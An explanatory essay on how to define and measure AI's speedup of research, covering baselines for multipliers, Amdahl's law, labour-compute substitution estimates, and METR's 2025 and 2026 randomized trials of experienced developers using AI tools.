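In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic to reduce a type of software error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. By that estimate, the task speedup was at least 48, since the work took no more than a month. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not have happened without AI, so the realistic alternative was to live with the errors and do something else. Calculating the value gain would require knowing what the fixes were worth compared with that other work.

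The research group Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long engineers' AI-assisted work would have taken without AI. It treats the estimated time saving as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

The estimate also depends on who would do the work without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) points out that a language model estimates how long a task would take an experienced engineer in general, while people mostly do the tasks they specialise in. If a task would take other engineers four hours but a specialist only two, the specialist's speedup from AI is half the estimated one.

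Kokotajlo and Lifland recognise that AI may change which lines of research a company pursues. To keep their forecast simple, they reduce all such differences to a single scale of progress, but someone still has to decide how much a discovery in one line of research is worth in terms of another.

### Discoveries beyond human reach

If people could never have made a discovery without AI, the multiplier is infinite on any single scale. The average of a finite number and an infinite one is also infinite, so Kokotajlo and Lifland's suggestion to read very large multipliers as averages over different fields can't be taken literally.

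Suppose people could never make 2 of the imaginary team's 12 advances without AI. No number of years without AI would then produce all 12, so a definition based on time gives an infinite multiplier. Counting advances per year still gives 12 ÷ 4 = 3, and leaving out those two advances gives 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. The definitions agree only if people could eventually do everything the team does with AI.

The most informative report would give the multiplier for advances that people could eventually make without AI and describe the others separately. In practice it may be impossible to tell which are which, since people might solve a problem in the next century that they failed to solve in the last. Very large finite multipliers are nearly as hard to check. *AI 2027* gives a multiplier of 2,000 for artificial superintelligence, which makes one week with AI equal to about 38 years without it, and nobody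 can say what a field would discover in that time.

### How questionnaires and policies word the comparison

Published questions and thresholds use several of these baselines, often without settling all the details.

| Source | What it measures | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Weeks of algorithmic progress | No AI newer than 2024 |
| Anthropic staff poll, March 2026 | One person's output | No AI models, on projects they would have worked on anyway |
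| METR survey, time question | Months needed to match the value of last month's work | The same person without access to AI |
| METR survey, staffing question | Number of people needed to replace the respondent | People with the same skills but no AI |
| Anthropic policy | Progress in AI capabilities | The pace of 2018–2024 |
| OpenAI policy | Time taken by a "generational" improvement | The pace of 2024 |

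Anthropic's poll has the most precisely worded of the personal questions because it specifies both the AI and the projects, but respondents may not have followed the wording closely. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they now do with AI, and Anthropic accepts that many may have overlooked subtleties in the definition.

METR's time question doesn't specify how long the person has been without AI. One respondent might imagine losing it at the start of the month, and another never having had it. The staffing question is clearer, since replacements with the respondent's present skills would have had no chance to readjust to working without AI. But its answers are in people rather than months, and METR expected them to be higher because work is hard to divide among people. The responses did not clearly confirm this.

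The two company policies use historical rates. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) to include a threshold for AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the overall pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic confirmed in April that it meant the overall pace. By the rule of thumb that Kwa takes from Greenblatt, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace with the same compute.

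Anthropic also counts only the acceleration that AI causes, so its threshold is not a purely historical comparison. Kwa considers a case in which researchers become 3.5 times as productive while compute grows eightfold over two years. Progress would be about 5.1 times as fast, but AI would account for a factor of only 2, and the rest would come from the extra chips. A company can observe the total speedup directly, but it has to estimate how much of it AI caused.

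OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats AI self-improvement as one of three areas of dangerous capability. One version of its highest threshold is AI that produces a generational improvement, such as the step from the model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and can keep doing so for several months. An online critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to tell which improvements are equivalent. Without those definitions, two people could use the same baseline year and still calculate different multipliers.

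### What a reported multiplier should state

Anyone who publishes a multiplier should give enough detail for someone else to reconstruct the comparison:

- the kind of progress or output it measures, and over what period
- the newest AI allowed in the baseline, and any uses of AI that remain allowed
- the staff and compute in each case
- how long people in the baseline have had to adjust
- whether they do the same projects or choose their own
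- any discoveries left out because people could not have made them
- how the baseline figure was obtained, whether from a trial, a survey or a guess

The imaginary team could report its comparison like this: "In 2026 we made 12 advances. Our managers estimate that the same people with the same computers would have made 5 without language models, given a year to readjust and a free choice of projects, so our multiplier is 2.4. We did not exclude any advance on the grounds that people could not have made it without AI." A reader who thinks the team would have made 6 advances without AI can then calculate a multiplier of 2.

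## Why faster tasks do not make research equally faster

Even with a clear baseline, how much AI speeds up research depends on how the tasks combine. The same task speedup can give a research multiplier of 2 or of 10 under different plausible assumptions about this.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest assumption is that research consists of a fixed list of tasks, done one after another. Suppose a project takes one unit of time and AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast. That share now takes *p*/*s*, while the rest still takes 1 − *p*, so

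speedup of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much one faster component speeds up a whole machine, also applies to research. If AI makes half the work in a project 100 times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of the old time, a speedup of 1.98. Even if AI did that half instantly, the speedup would only be 2.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Instant |
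|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

Making half the work 100 times as fast saves exactly as much time as making 99% of it twice as fast. Past a certain point, the share of the work that AI speeds up matters more than how much faster that work gets.

The law is exact only if people keep the same mix of tasks, and they usually don't. The imaginary team with the coding agent spent half its week on code. If coding became 100 times as fast, the team would do its old mix of work 1.98 times as fast. But if it moved most of its coding hours to other work, its value gain would be about 3.3, by the same harmonic mean as before. The limit on that gain would rise from 2 to 4. A limit would remain because extra code is worth little to people who have no time to think about it.

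### When better experiments get around the limit

The reply from Kokotajlo and Lifland, that AI could also choose better experiments, treats progress as a product of two factors:

pace of progress = experiments per month × progress per experiment

Amdahl's law limits only the number of experiments. If AI doubles that number and also picks experiments three times as valuable, progress is six times as fast, even if half the work goes no faster. AI may also make a slow task unnecessary. For example, a company might train on synthetic data instead of collecting data from people.

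Amdahl's law applies to work with a fixed specification, such as reproducing a published result or running required safety tests. Better judgement about what to try does not shorten a test that the company has to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland are right about open-ended goals, such as finding a cheaper way to train models, where researchers can choose among many approaches.

The gain from choosing experiments better depends on how many are now wasted. If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, an AI that always picked the successful ones would raise progress per experiment tenfold. To do better, it would also have to find larger improvements. Kokotajlo and Lifland think choosing experiments better could eventually bring a gain of at least a factor of 1,000. That is a long extrapolation from the factor of 3.25 that eight of their friends saw between the best and the median researchers.

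Their reply also depends on the AI having good judgement. A system that only writes code leaves the choice of experiments to people, so Amdahl's law describes its effect fairly well, apart from the gains from using compute more flexibly. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that AI helped more with coding than with choosing experiments. A year later Claude Mythos Preview was beating human researchers in a test of research decisions, so Amdahl's law may already limit the speedup less than it did.

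### How well labour can replace computing power

Labour is only one of the things AI research needs. Researchers also need experimental compute to test their ideas, and AI that thinks faster doesn't produce more chips. Economists often describe such a process with a production function that has a *constant elasticity of substitution*. If *L* is research labour and *K* is experimental compute, both as multiples of their starting levels and with equal weights, then

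pace of progress = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When the price of labour rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits the pace of research. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*.

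The elasticity makes a large difference when AI multiplies the labour and compute stays the same:

| Elasticity | 30 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5 | 266 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 5.5 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is a harmonic mean and gives the same answers as Amdahl's law with half the work sped up. Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which uses exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, corresponds to an elasticity of 1 with slightly unequal weights. It turns 30 times the labour into a speedup of 6.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland's extrapolation from their poll about having a tenth of the compute also takes the form implied by an elasticity of 1, so the speedup has no upper limit.

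There are good arguments on both sides about how far extra labour can make up for limited compute. More labour can save compute through careful design, small trial runs and better choices about what to test. But people who doubt that AI can greatly speed up its own development argue that ideas eventually need expensive tests, however much thought has gone into them.

### Two opposite estimates from company data

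Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine whether compute and labour are substitutes in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared each company's ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. If companies bought far more compute per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute, the two are probably substitutes.

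One study's baseline model gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which would make it easy to substitute one for the other. A second model replaced compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Each such experiment needs more compute as those models grow. The elasticity in this model was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments. With equal weights and fixed compute, 30 times the labour would make progress almost 12 times as fast at an elasticity of 2.58 and no faster at zero.

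The economic models give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. The price of a single calculation fell sharply relative to wages while the share of spending that went to staff also fell, as if companies were replacing labour with compute. But AI models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on compute even as its relative price rose, which suggests that labour couldn't replace it.

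We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company in every year. Since the number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, they in effect assumed that this number never changed, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and they had to estimate many wages from sources such as job advertisements.

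The baseline model has better data but also fails a test. If it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs should leave the elasticity about the same, but doing so lowers it from 2.58 to −0.10. The baseline estimate also falls to 1.49 in data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 means that the inputs are complements rather than substitutes. In practice this difference matters less than it seems, because an elasticity of 0.89 with equal weights implies a maximum speedup of more than 300 times, and 30 times the labour would give a speedup of 4.6 times.

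Better statistical methods could not extract much more from 27 observations of four companies, because wages, staff and compute all changed together. None of these companies had anything like a thirtyfold jump in labour with fixed compute. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomized trials, which could vary labour and compute separately.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Much of this disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If results from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest training runs carry over to those runs, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful tests. If they don't, fast AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for large experiments.

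In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models of up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) with and without improvements that researchers had introduced over the past decade. Most improvements cut compute by less than half, and the reductions hardly changed with scale. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformers that current language models use. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

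Extrapolating to the scale of notable models in 2023 gives an estimated efficiency gain of about 3,360 times since 2012. At a smaller scale of 10^16 operations, the gain may have been only about 20 times. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the larger figure on a logarithmic scale. These estimates are less certain than the experimental results because they depend on extending trends from tiny models to much larger ones. They also leave out advances since 2023, including most of the work on reasoning models.

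If the pattern holds, a company with fixed compute would find it harder to benefit from new algorithms and to recognise the good ones. A method that looks mediocre in small tests might prove as important as the transformer at large scale. AI could help by getting better at predicting which results will improve with scale, but it would have few large experiments to learn from.

Scale dependence also means that some algorithmic progress involves no new research. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that trains the same transformer design with more compute each year. The algorithm never changes, but its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, and not at all when compared with a simpler transformer. Faster researchers can't speed up this kind of progress, because it comes from buying more chips.

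### Faster workers and more workers

Thirty times the labour can mean 30 times as many workers or workers who are 30 times as fast, and extra speed usually helps more. Suppose a project has ten steps that can't be divided among workers, and each step needs the result of the one before. A worker who is 30 times as fast finishes in a thirtieth of the time, but 30 ordinary workers finish no sooner than one.

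If everything in a laboratory ran 30 times as fast, including its computers, its research would also speed up 30-fold, because the same events would take less time. Thirty copies of the laboratory would achieve less, since many would make the same discoveries. Growth economists account for this with a penalty for parallel work, so that doubling research effort less than doubles the pace of progress.

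AI speeds up the researchers but not the computers that run their experiments. To a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast, an experiment that takes a day seems to take a month. Because of this wait, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that workers who are 30 times as fast would make research only 7 times as fast. They estimated that having 30 times as many workers would multiply the speed by only another 3, even though the extra workers could also pursue theory and other research that needs little compute.

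A company can, to some extent, run fewer copies of an AI in exchange for making each copy faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected their fictional company to be able to run about 200,000 copies of an AI researcher in 2027, which they treat as equal to 50,000 workers who are each 30 times as fast as the best human. Specialised chips might run a smaller group up to five times faster still. These figures describe how much labour the company would have, and its research would speed up by much less.

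### Weak links

The same reasoning applies to research outside AI. Economists call a task that holds back a whole process a weak link. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research in any field as a set of tasks that people or machines can do. In his main examples, the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, which is again the harmonic-mean case, but a laboratory can also move its budget to wherever it helps most.

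In one example, machines account for a third of research spending, roughly the non-labour share of US research costs. If these machines became infinitely productive, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, because the laboratory can also spend the freed third of its budget on more researchers, which multiplies the pace by 1.5 again. If AI can improve only half of the machines' work, because the rest depends on things like microscopes and buildings, the speedup is 1.44.

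Research speeds up much more when AI takes over tasks from people. In the same example, if AI automated a quarter of researchers' tasks and all machines were infinitely productive, research would be at most 4 times as fast. Automating 90% of the tasks would raise that limit to 225 times. For a tenfold speedup, AI would have to take over at least about half the tasks, no matter how well it did them.

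Benjamin Jones supports the elasticity of 0.5 with an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study compared teams of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also argues from history that although computers take a minute to run regressions that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

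Charles Jones (2026) makes a similar point about the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. People using a desktop computer today have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, partly because they still have to decide which hypotheses to test. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that US businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. The estimate depends on ChatGPT's answers about when businesses automated each task, a method that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

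Past machines left people to choose the hypotheses, but AI may take over that task too, so their history gives little guidance about AI that can do nearly all of research. It does suggest that most of the speedup would come late, as AI took over the last few human tasks.

The exact elasticity matters a great deal before then. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies a task model to AI research and derives a ceiling on research effort. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks and people must do the rest, even unlimited AI labour can multiply the effort by at most

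(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is now the elasticity between tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. If AI could do half the tasks, the ceiling would be 5.9 at 0.61, but 2 at the bottom of the range and 59 at the top. The value of 0.61 comes from an economic model by Epoch AI and not from measurements of AI research. Tadepalli also leaves experimental compute out of the model, so a shortage of chips for experiments could keep research well below these ceilings.

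### Checking the work

As AI produces more, people may spend more of their time checking its work. Suppose a program takes ten hours by hand, nine to write and one to check. AI writes it in ten minutes, but the researcher now needs two hours to check it because they don't know how it works. The task speedup is 10 ÷ 2.17, or about 4.6. Even if AI wrote the program instantly, the speedup would only be 5, but halving the checking time would raise it to about 8.6.

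A research group faces the same limit when AI can run more experiments than its members can review. If they check only a sample, they may build on false results and lose the time they saved. Benjamin Jones expects verification to become a separate task in research where one mistake can ruin the result, and thinks AI that can check its own work may be critical for reducing this extra work. Some AI research is well suited to this, since a program can test whether a new training method reaches the same score with less compute. Judging whether an experiment tested the right thing is harder to automate.

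### From better algorithms to better AI

Even a correct multiplier for algorithmic progress overstates how much faster AI as a whole improves, because growth in training compute does not speed up with it. If algorithms contribute a share *a* of current progress and AI multiplies their pace by *m*, then

overall speedup = *a* × *m* + (1 − *a*)

With Kokotajlo and Lifland's share of one half, the formula gives an overall speedup of 3 for their superhuman coder and 13 for their superhuman AI researcher. Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula puts no ceiling on the speedup, because better algorithms can improve AI without waiting for more chips.

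The share of progress that comes from software is uncertain. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons, with a range from 31% to 71%. If algorithmic progress became 5 times as fast, overall progress would be 2.8 times as fast, or between 2.2 and 3.8 times across that range. The formula also assumes that algorithms and compute contribute separately. If many algorithmic gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute would reduce both contributions.

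## The METR trials of experienced developers, 2025 and 2026

All the calculations in the previous section start from a task speedup, which a randomized trial can measure directly. METR has run two such trials with experienced programmers working on their own projects. In the first, in early 2025, the programmers took longer on tasks where they could use AI. In the second, which began that August, programmers probably took less time with AI, but by then so many disliked working without it that METR could not tell how much less.

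### How the 2025 trial worked

METR wanted to know when AI might begin to greatly accelerate AI research. This was a slightly new direction for the organisation, which had previously contributed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their own models (Willison, 2025). For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. One participant, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

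The developers listed real tasks that their projects needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. After they estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on it. The researchers paid the developers $150 an hour. They had considered paying a bonus for each finished task, but this might have tempted people to lower their standards or divide the work into more pieces.

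Because the developers listed the tasks in advance, AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Earlier field studies counted outputs such as lines of code or finished code changes, which can rise without more work getting done. In this trial, writing twice as much code to fix the same bug would not have improved the result.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only 44% had used Cursor before, so everyone had a live training session, and the researchers sent occasional tips later. On tasks without AI, developers could still use search engines. In both cases, the recorded time included making any corrections requested in code review, so time spent fixing AI's mistakes at that stage counted too.

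### Tasks took 19% longer with AI

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Becker and colleagues' main estimate is that allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, a task speedup of 0.84. METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, as 2% to 39% longer, or a speedup of 0.98 to 0.72. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

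Simply comparing the average times would have given a slowdown of 34%. Some of this was bad luck, because the coin flips happened to give the AI group slightly harder tasks. The developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes each without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other group. Becker and colleagues corrected for the difference with a regression, a formula fitted to the data:

log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F* + ε

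*T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of its time without AI, and *AI* is 1 if the task was randomly assigned to allow AI and 0 if it wasn't. The constant α sets the general level, δ measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and ε covers everything else. The percentage change due to AI is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown means β is about 0.17. Because the regression uses logarithms, it compares times in percentage terms, so an increase from 20 minutes to 30 counts as much as one from two hours to three.

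The slowdown does not depend much on these choices. Other versions of the regression gave similar results. The developers reported their own working times, which gave a slowdown of 24% on the tasks with screen recordings. The lengths of those recordings gave 25%. About 12% of the tasks had not gone through review when the trial ended, so the researchers had to assume how long the corrections would take. Extreme assumptions in either direction left the slowdown between 14% and 23%.

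The 2025 figure applies to early-2025 tools and does not estimate how AI affects programmers now. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Claude 4 Opus or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out.

### The gap between perceived and measured speed

The result surprised nearly everyone involved. Becker and colleagues had asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict it, offering up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. The experts had detailed information about the trial but expected even larger gains than the developers did.

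| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' prediction | 39% less | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers' prediction | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84 |

After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had sped them up, although they had done many similar tasks with and without it. They estimated a speedup of 1.25, about 1.5 times the measured value. One reason may be that nobody does the same task twice, so a developer who spends two hours on a bug with AI never finds out how long it would have taken by hand. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for speed. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor.

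Dividing every self-reported speedup by 1.5 would be wrong. Kwa thinks part of the error came from inexperience with AI, which is less common now. But the result has made METR more careful about self-reports. In its 2026 survey of technical workers, METR's own staff gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group, perhaps because they had this trial in mind.

The developers were better at comparing tasks than at judging AI's overall effect. Their forecasts of task times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times (1 would be perfect). They could also tell to some extent which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. This ability caused a problem in the second trial, because developers could use it to decide which tasks to leave out.

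### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using interviews, screen recordings and comparisons between different kinds of task. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not decide about the other ten. Most of these comparisons are imprecise because the study had only 246 tasks, and the researchers treat them as suggestive.

One of the five factors is the developers' over-optimism about AI. They didn't have to use it, so if they had known when it would help, they could have used it only then and lost no time. Because they overestimated its benefits, they also used it when it slowed them down.

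They also knew their projects very well, which left AI less to contribute. The slowdown was larger on familiar kinds of task. One developer, using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. Another, who maintained a very specialised part of a project, thought an AI agent had no chance of doing better there.

The remaining three explanations concern the AI's weaknesses. It performed poorly on large, complicated projects, where it sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code. It lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as that an odd-looking line was needed to keep older data working. It was also unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and most said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing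 everything and writing the code by hand.

The screen recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work and another 4% waiting for it. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, these activities would take about 15 minutes, most of the 19-minute delay. The developers also spent time writing instructions for the AI, and they didn't save enough time on coding and looking things up to offset all this.

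The recordings and further checks also helped to rule out faults in the trial itself. Developers used AI in only 3 of the 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden. Those who used a similar code editor with and without AI had a slowdown of 24%, so an unfamiliar editor probably didn't cause the slowdown. Abandoned tasks probably didn't cause it either, since developers who finished everything they had committed to had a slowdown of 21%.

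### Objections to the 2025 result

Some of the developers may not have been good enough at using AI, but those who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those who didn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The only developer initially recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that longer practice helped. After the paper came out, a second developer corrected their answers to say they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and including them reduced the average gain for developers with more than 50 hours to about zero.

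Two people are too few to show whether long practice with AI helps. Even a clear gain among experienced users would be hard to interpret, because people who rely on AI may become slower without it. Becker and colleagues mention this possibility, and the same loss of skill also affects baselines for whole companies.

lmorchard, a programmer who had spent the previous month on AI-assisted coding, objected that the trial had a small sample and a specific setting, and that its result contradicted the programmer's own experience. The trial itself is a reason to distrust such impressions, but the point about the sample is fair. The coin flips make the result informative about these 16 people and their tasks. They do not make the 16 people typical of programmers. When the researchers used a method that allows for differences between developers as well as between tasks, the confidence interval became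 somewhat wider. Since the published interval already starts at only 2%, this leaves little certainty that early-2025 AI slowed down even other experienced developers on similar projects.

Becker and colleagues warned readers not to conclude from the trial that AI fails to speed up most software developers, or that future AI would not help in the same setting. Their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, so the trial's findings and lmorchard's account could both be accurate. METR (2025) later explained that it tries to prevent predictable misunderstandings of surprising results without distorting the results to fit its own views.

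Developers may also have done more thorough work when they had AI. With it, they wrote 47% more code per hour they had expected the tasks to take, though chance could explain the difference. Kwa later compared code from ten developers who had worked both with and without AI and found that they wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines with it. If the additional code was useful, the 19% slowdown overstates the productivity they lost. But AI often writes more lines than necessary. The developers who said AI had led them to do more than planned were also slowed less than the others, which is hard to explain if the extra work caused the slowdown.

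The trial may also have missed the people AI helped most, since heavy users would have had to give it up for about half their tasks. Nobody raised this when the researchers were recruiting, but one participant said afterwards that they would probably not join another trial for this reason.

### The second trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues described in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part, providing more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. During 2025, more open-source developers had begun to use agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision.

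| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84 |
| 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 |

Both new results are consistent with AI making no difference to speed. There is stronger evidence that AI's effect has improved since the first trial. The estimated speedup multiplier rose from 0.84 to 1.22, a factor of 1.45. If the two estimates are statistically independent, their confidence intervals imply a range of roughly 1.05 to 2 for this factor. However, the second estimate does not include six of the original developers, so some of the increase may come from which developers returned.

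The smaller gain among the new developers is unexpected. Some of their projects were smaller, newer and less mature, so AI should have had fewer of the difficulties that seemed to explain the 2025 slowdown. If those explanations were right, the new developers should have gained more than the returning ones. The two confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. The new developers may also have kept more of the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial.

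Readers have misunderstood the new figures in opposite ways. METR reports speedup as a change in time taken, so it writes an 18% reduction as a speedup of "−18%". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, apparently because it treats −18% as another slowdown. Others have presented the second trial as proof that AI makes developers 18% more productive. Bowley (2026) pointed out in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR considers the data too compromised to support such a claim.

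### Missing tasks and missing developers

METR's main concern is that the trial left out the work that AI speeds up most. Developers still had to list their tasks before the coin flip, knowing that they might have to do any of them by hand. In surveys, 30% to 50% of them told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take AI 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand, which is a task speedup of 10 by that developer's estimate.

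In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI makes five of them 4 times as fast and the other five 1.1 times as fast. With AI, the first five take 15 minutes each and the others about 55, so the whole list takes 5.8 hours instead of 10, a true speedup of 1.7. If the developer withholds the first five tasks, the trial would measure a speedup of 1.1.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speedup found |
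|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Eight, withholding two with large gains | 8 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Only the five with small gains | 5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The coin flips in this example still give a correct answer for the tasks in the trial, but random assignment can't provide information about tasks that nobody submitted. A larger trial would only measure 1.1 more precisely. METR's regression would be even further off, because it averages percentage changes rather than hours. For the full list of ten tasks, it would give a speedup of 2.1.

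The same thing happens when developers who don't want to work without AI stay out of the trial. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse, but METR thinks the main cause was that developers expected more from AI.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the tasks that turn out to be hardest without AI, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. The regression can correct for difficulty that developers expected, but not for difficulty they discovered partway through.

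Agents create a different problem, because a developer can do something else while an agent works. Suppose a bug takes an hour to fix by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and works on another project for the other 50. The task speedup is 1 if the developer records the full hour, but 6 if they record only the 10 minutes. Dividing a day's work among tasks is even harder when several agents run at once, and some developers told METR that they found it difficult to report their time.

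Some participants also said that the quality of the code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI. Others had started choosing different kinds of tasks because agents were good at them. Even an accurate measure of time would therefore not measure the gain in value.

METR considers its figures a likely lower bound on the benefit to these developers, but only very weak evidence of how large that benefit is. Most developers did not report holding back tasks, which limits the error. But the developers missing from the sample are the most active users of AI, and they especially interest forecasters because they are probably more like the staff of AI companies.

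METR is more confident about the direction of the effect. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the newer models cause "material acceleration", based partly on conversations with participants. Kwa goes further and treats developers' unwillingness to work without AI as a sign that the speedup is large. This argument calls for caution, because most participants in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down. People may refuse to give up a tool because it makes their work more pleasant. Still, if a developer really can do 20 hours of work in 2, pleasure is unlikely to explain the whole preference.

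### How much the effect varied

METR published the data from the second trial, so other people could check whether AI helped much more on some tasks, or helped some developers much more than others. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found that tasks took about 6% less time with AI for returning and new developers combined. AI reduced the time by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on all other tasks.

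This fits the first trial, in which developers could partly identify the tasks that suited AI. It supports METR's concern, because developers who withhold the tasks with the largest expected savings will tend to remove some of the largest real savings. But a 12% reduction is modest for tasks on which developers expected to save an hour or more. The tasks they withheld may also have had smaller gains than they believed.

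Differences between developers were larger. TFD estimates that the developer who gained the most took 25% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.33. This is the highest of 57 uncertain estimates, so luck probably explains part of it, although TFD's method reduces the effect of luck by pulling extreme results towards the average.

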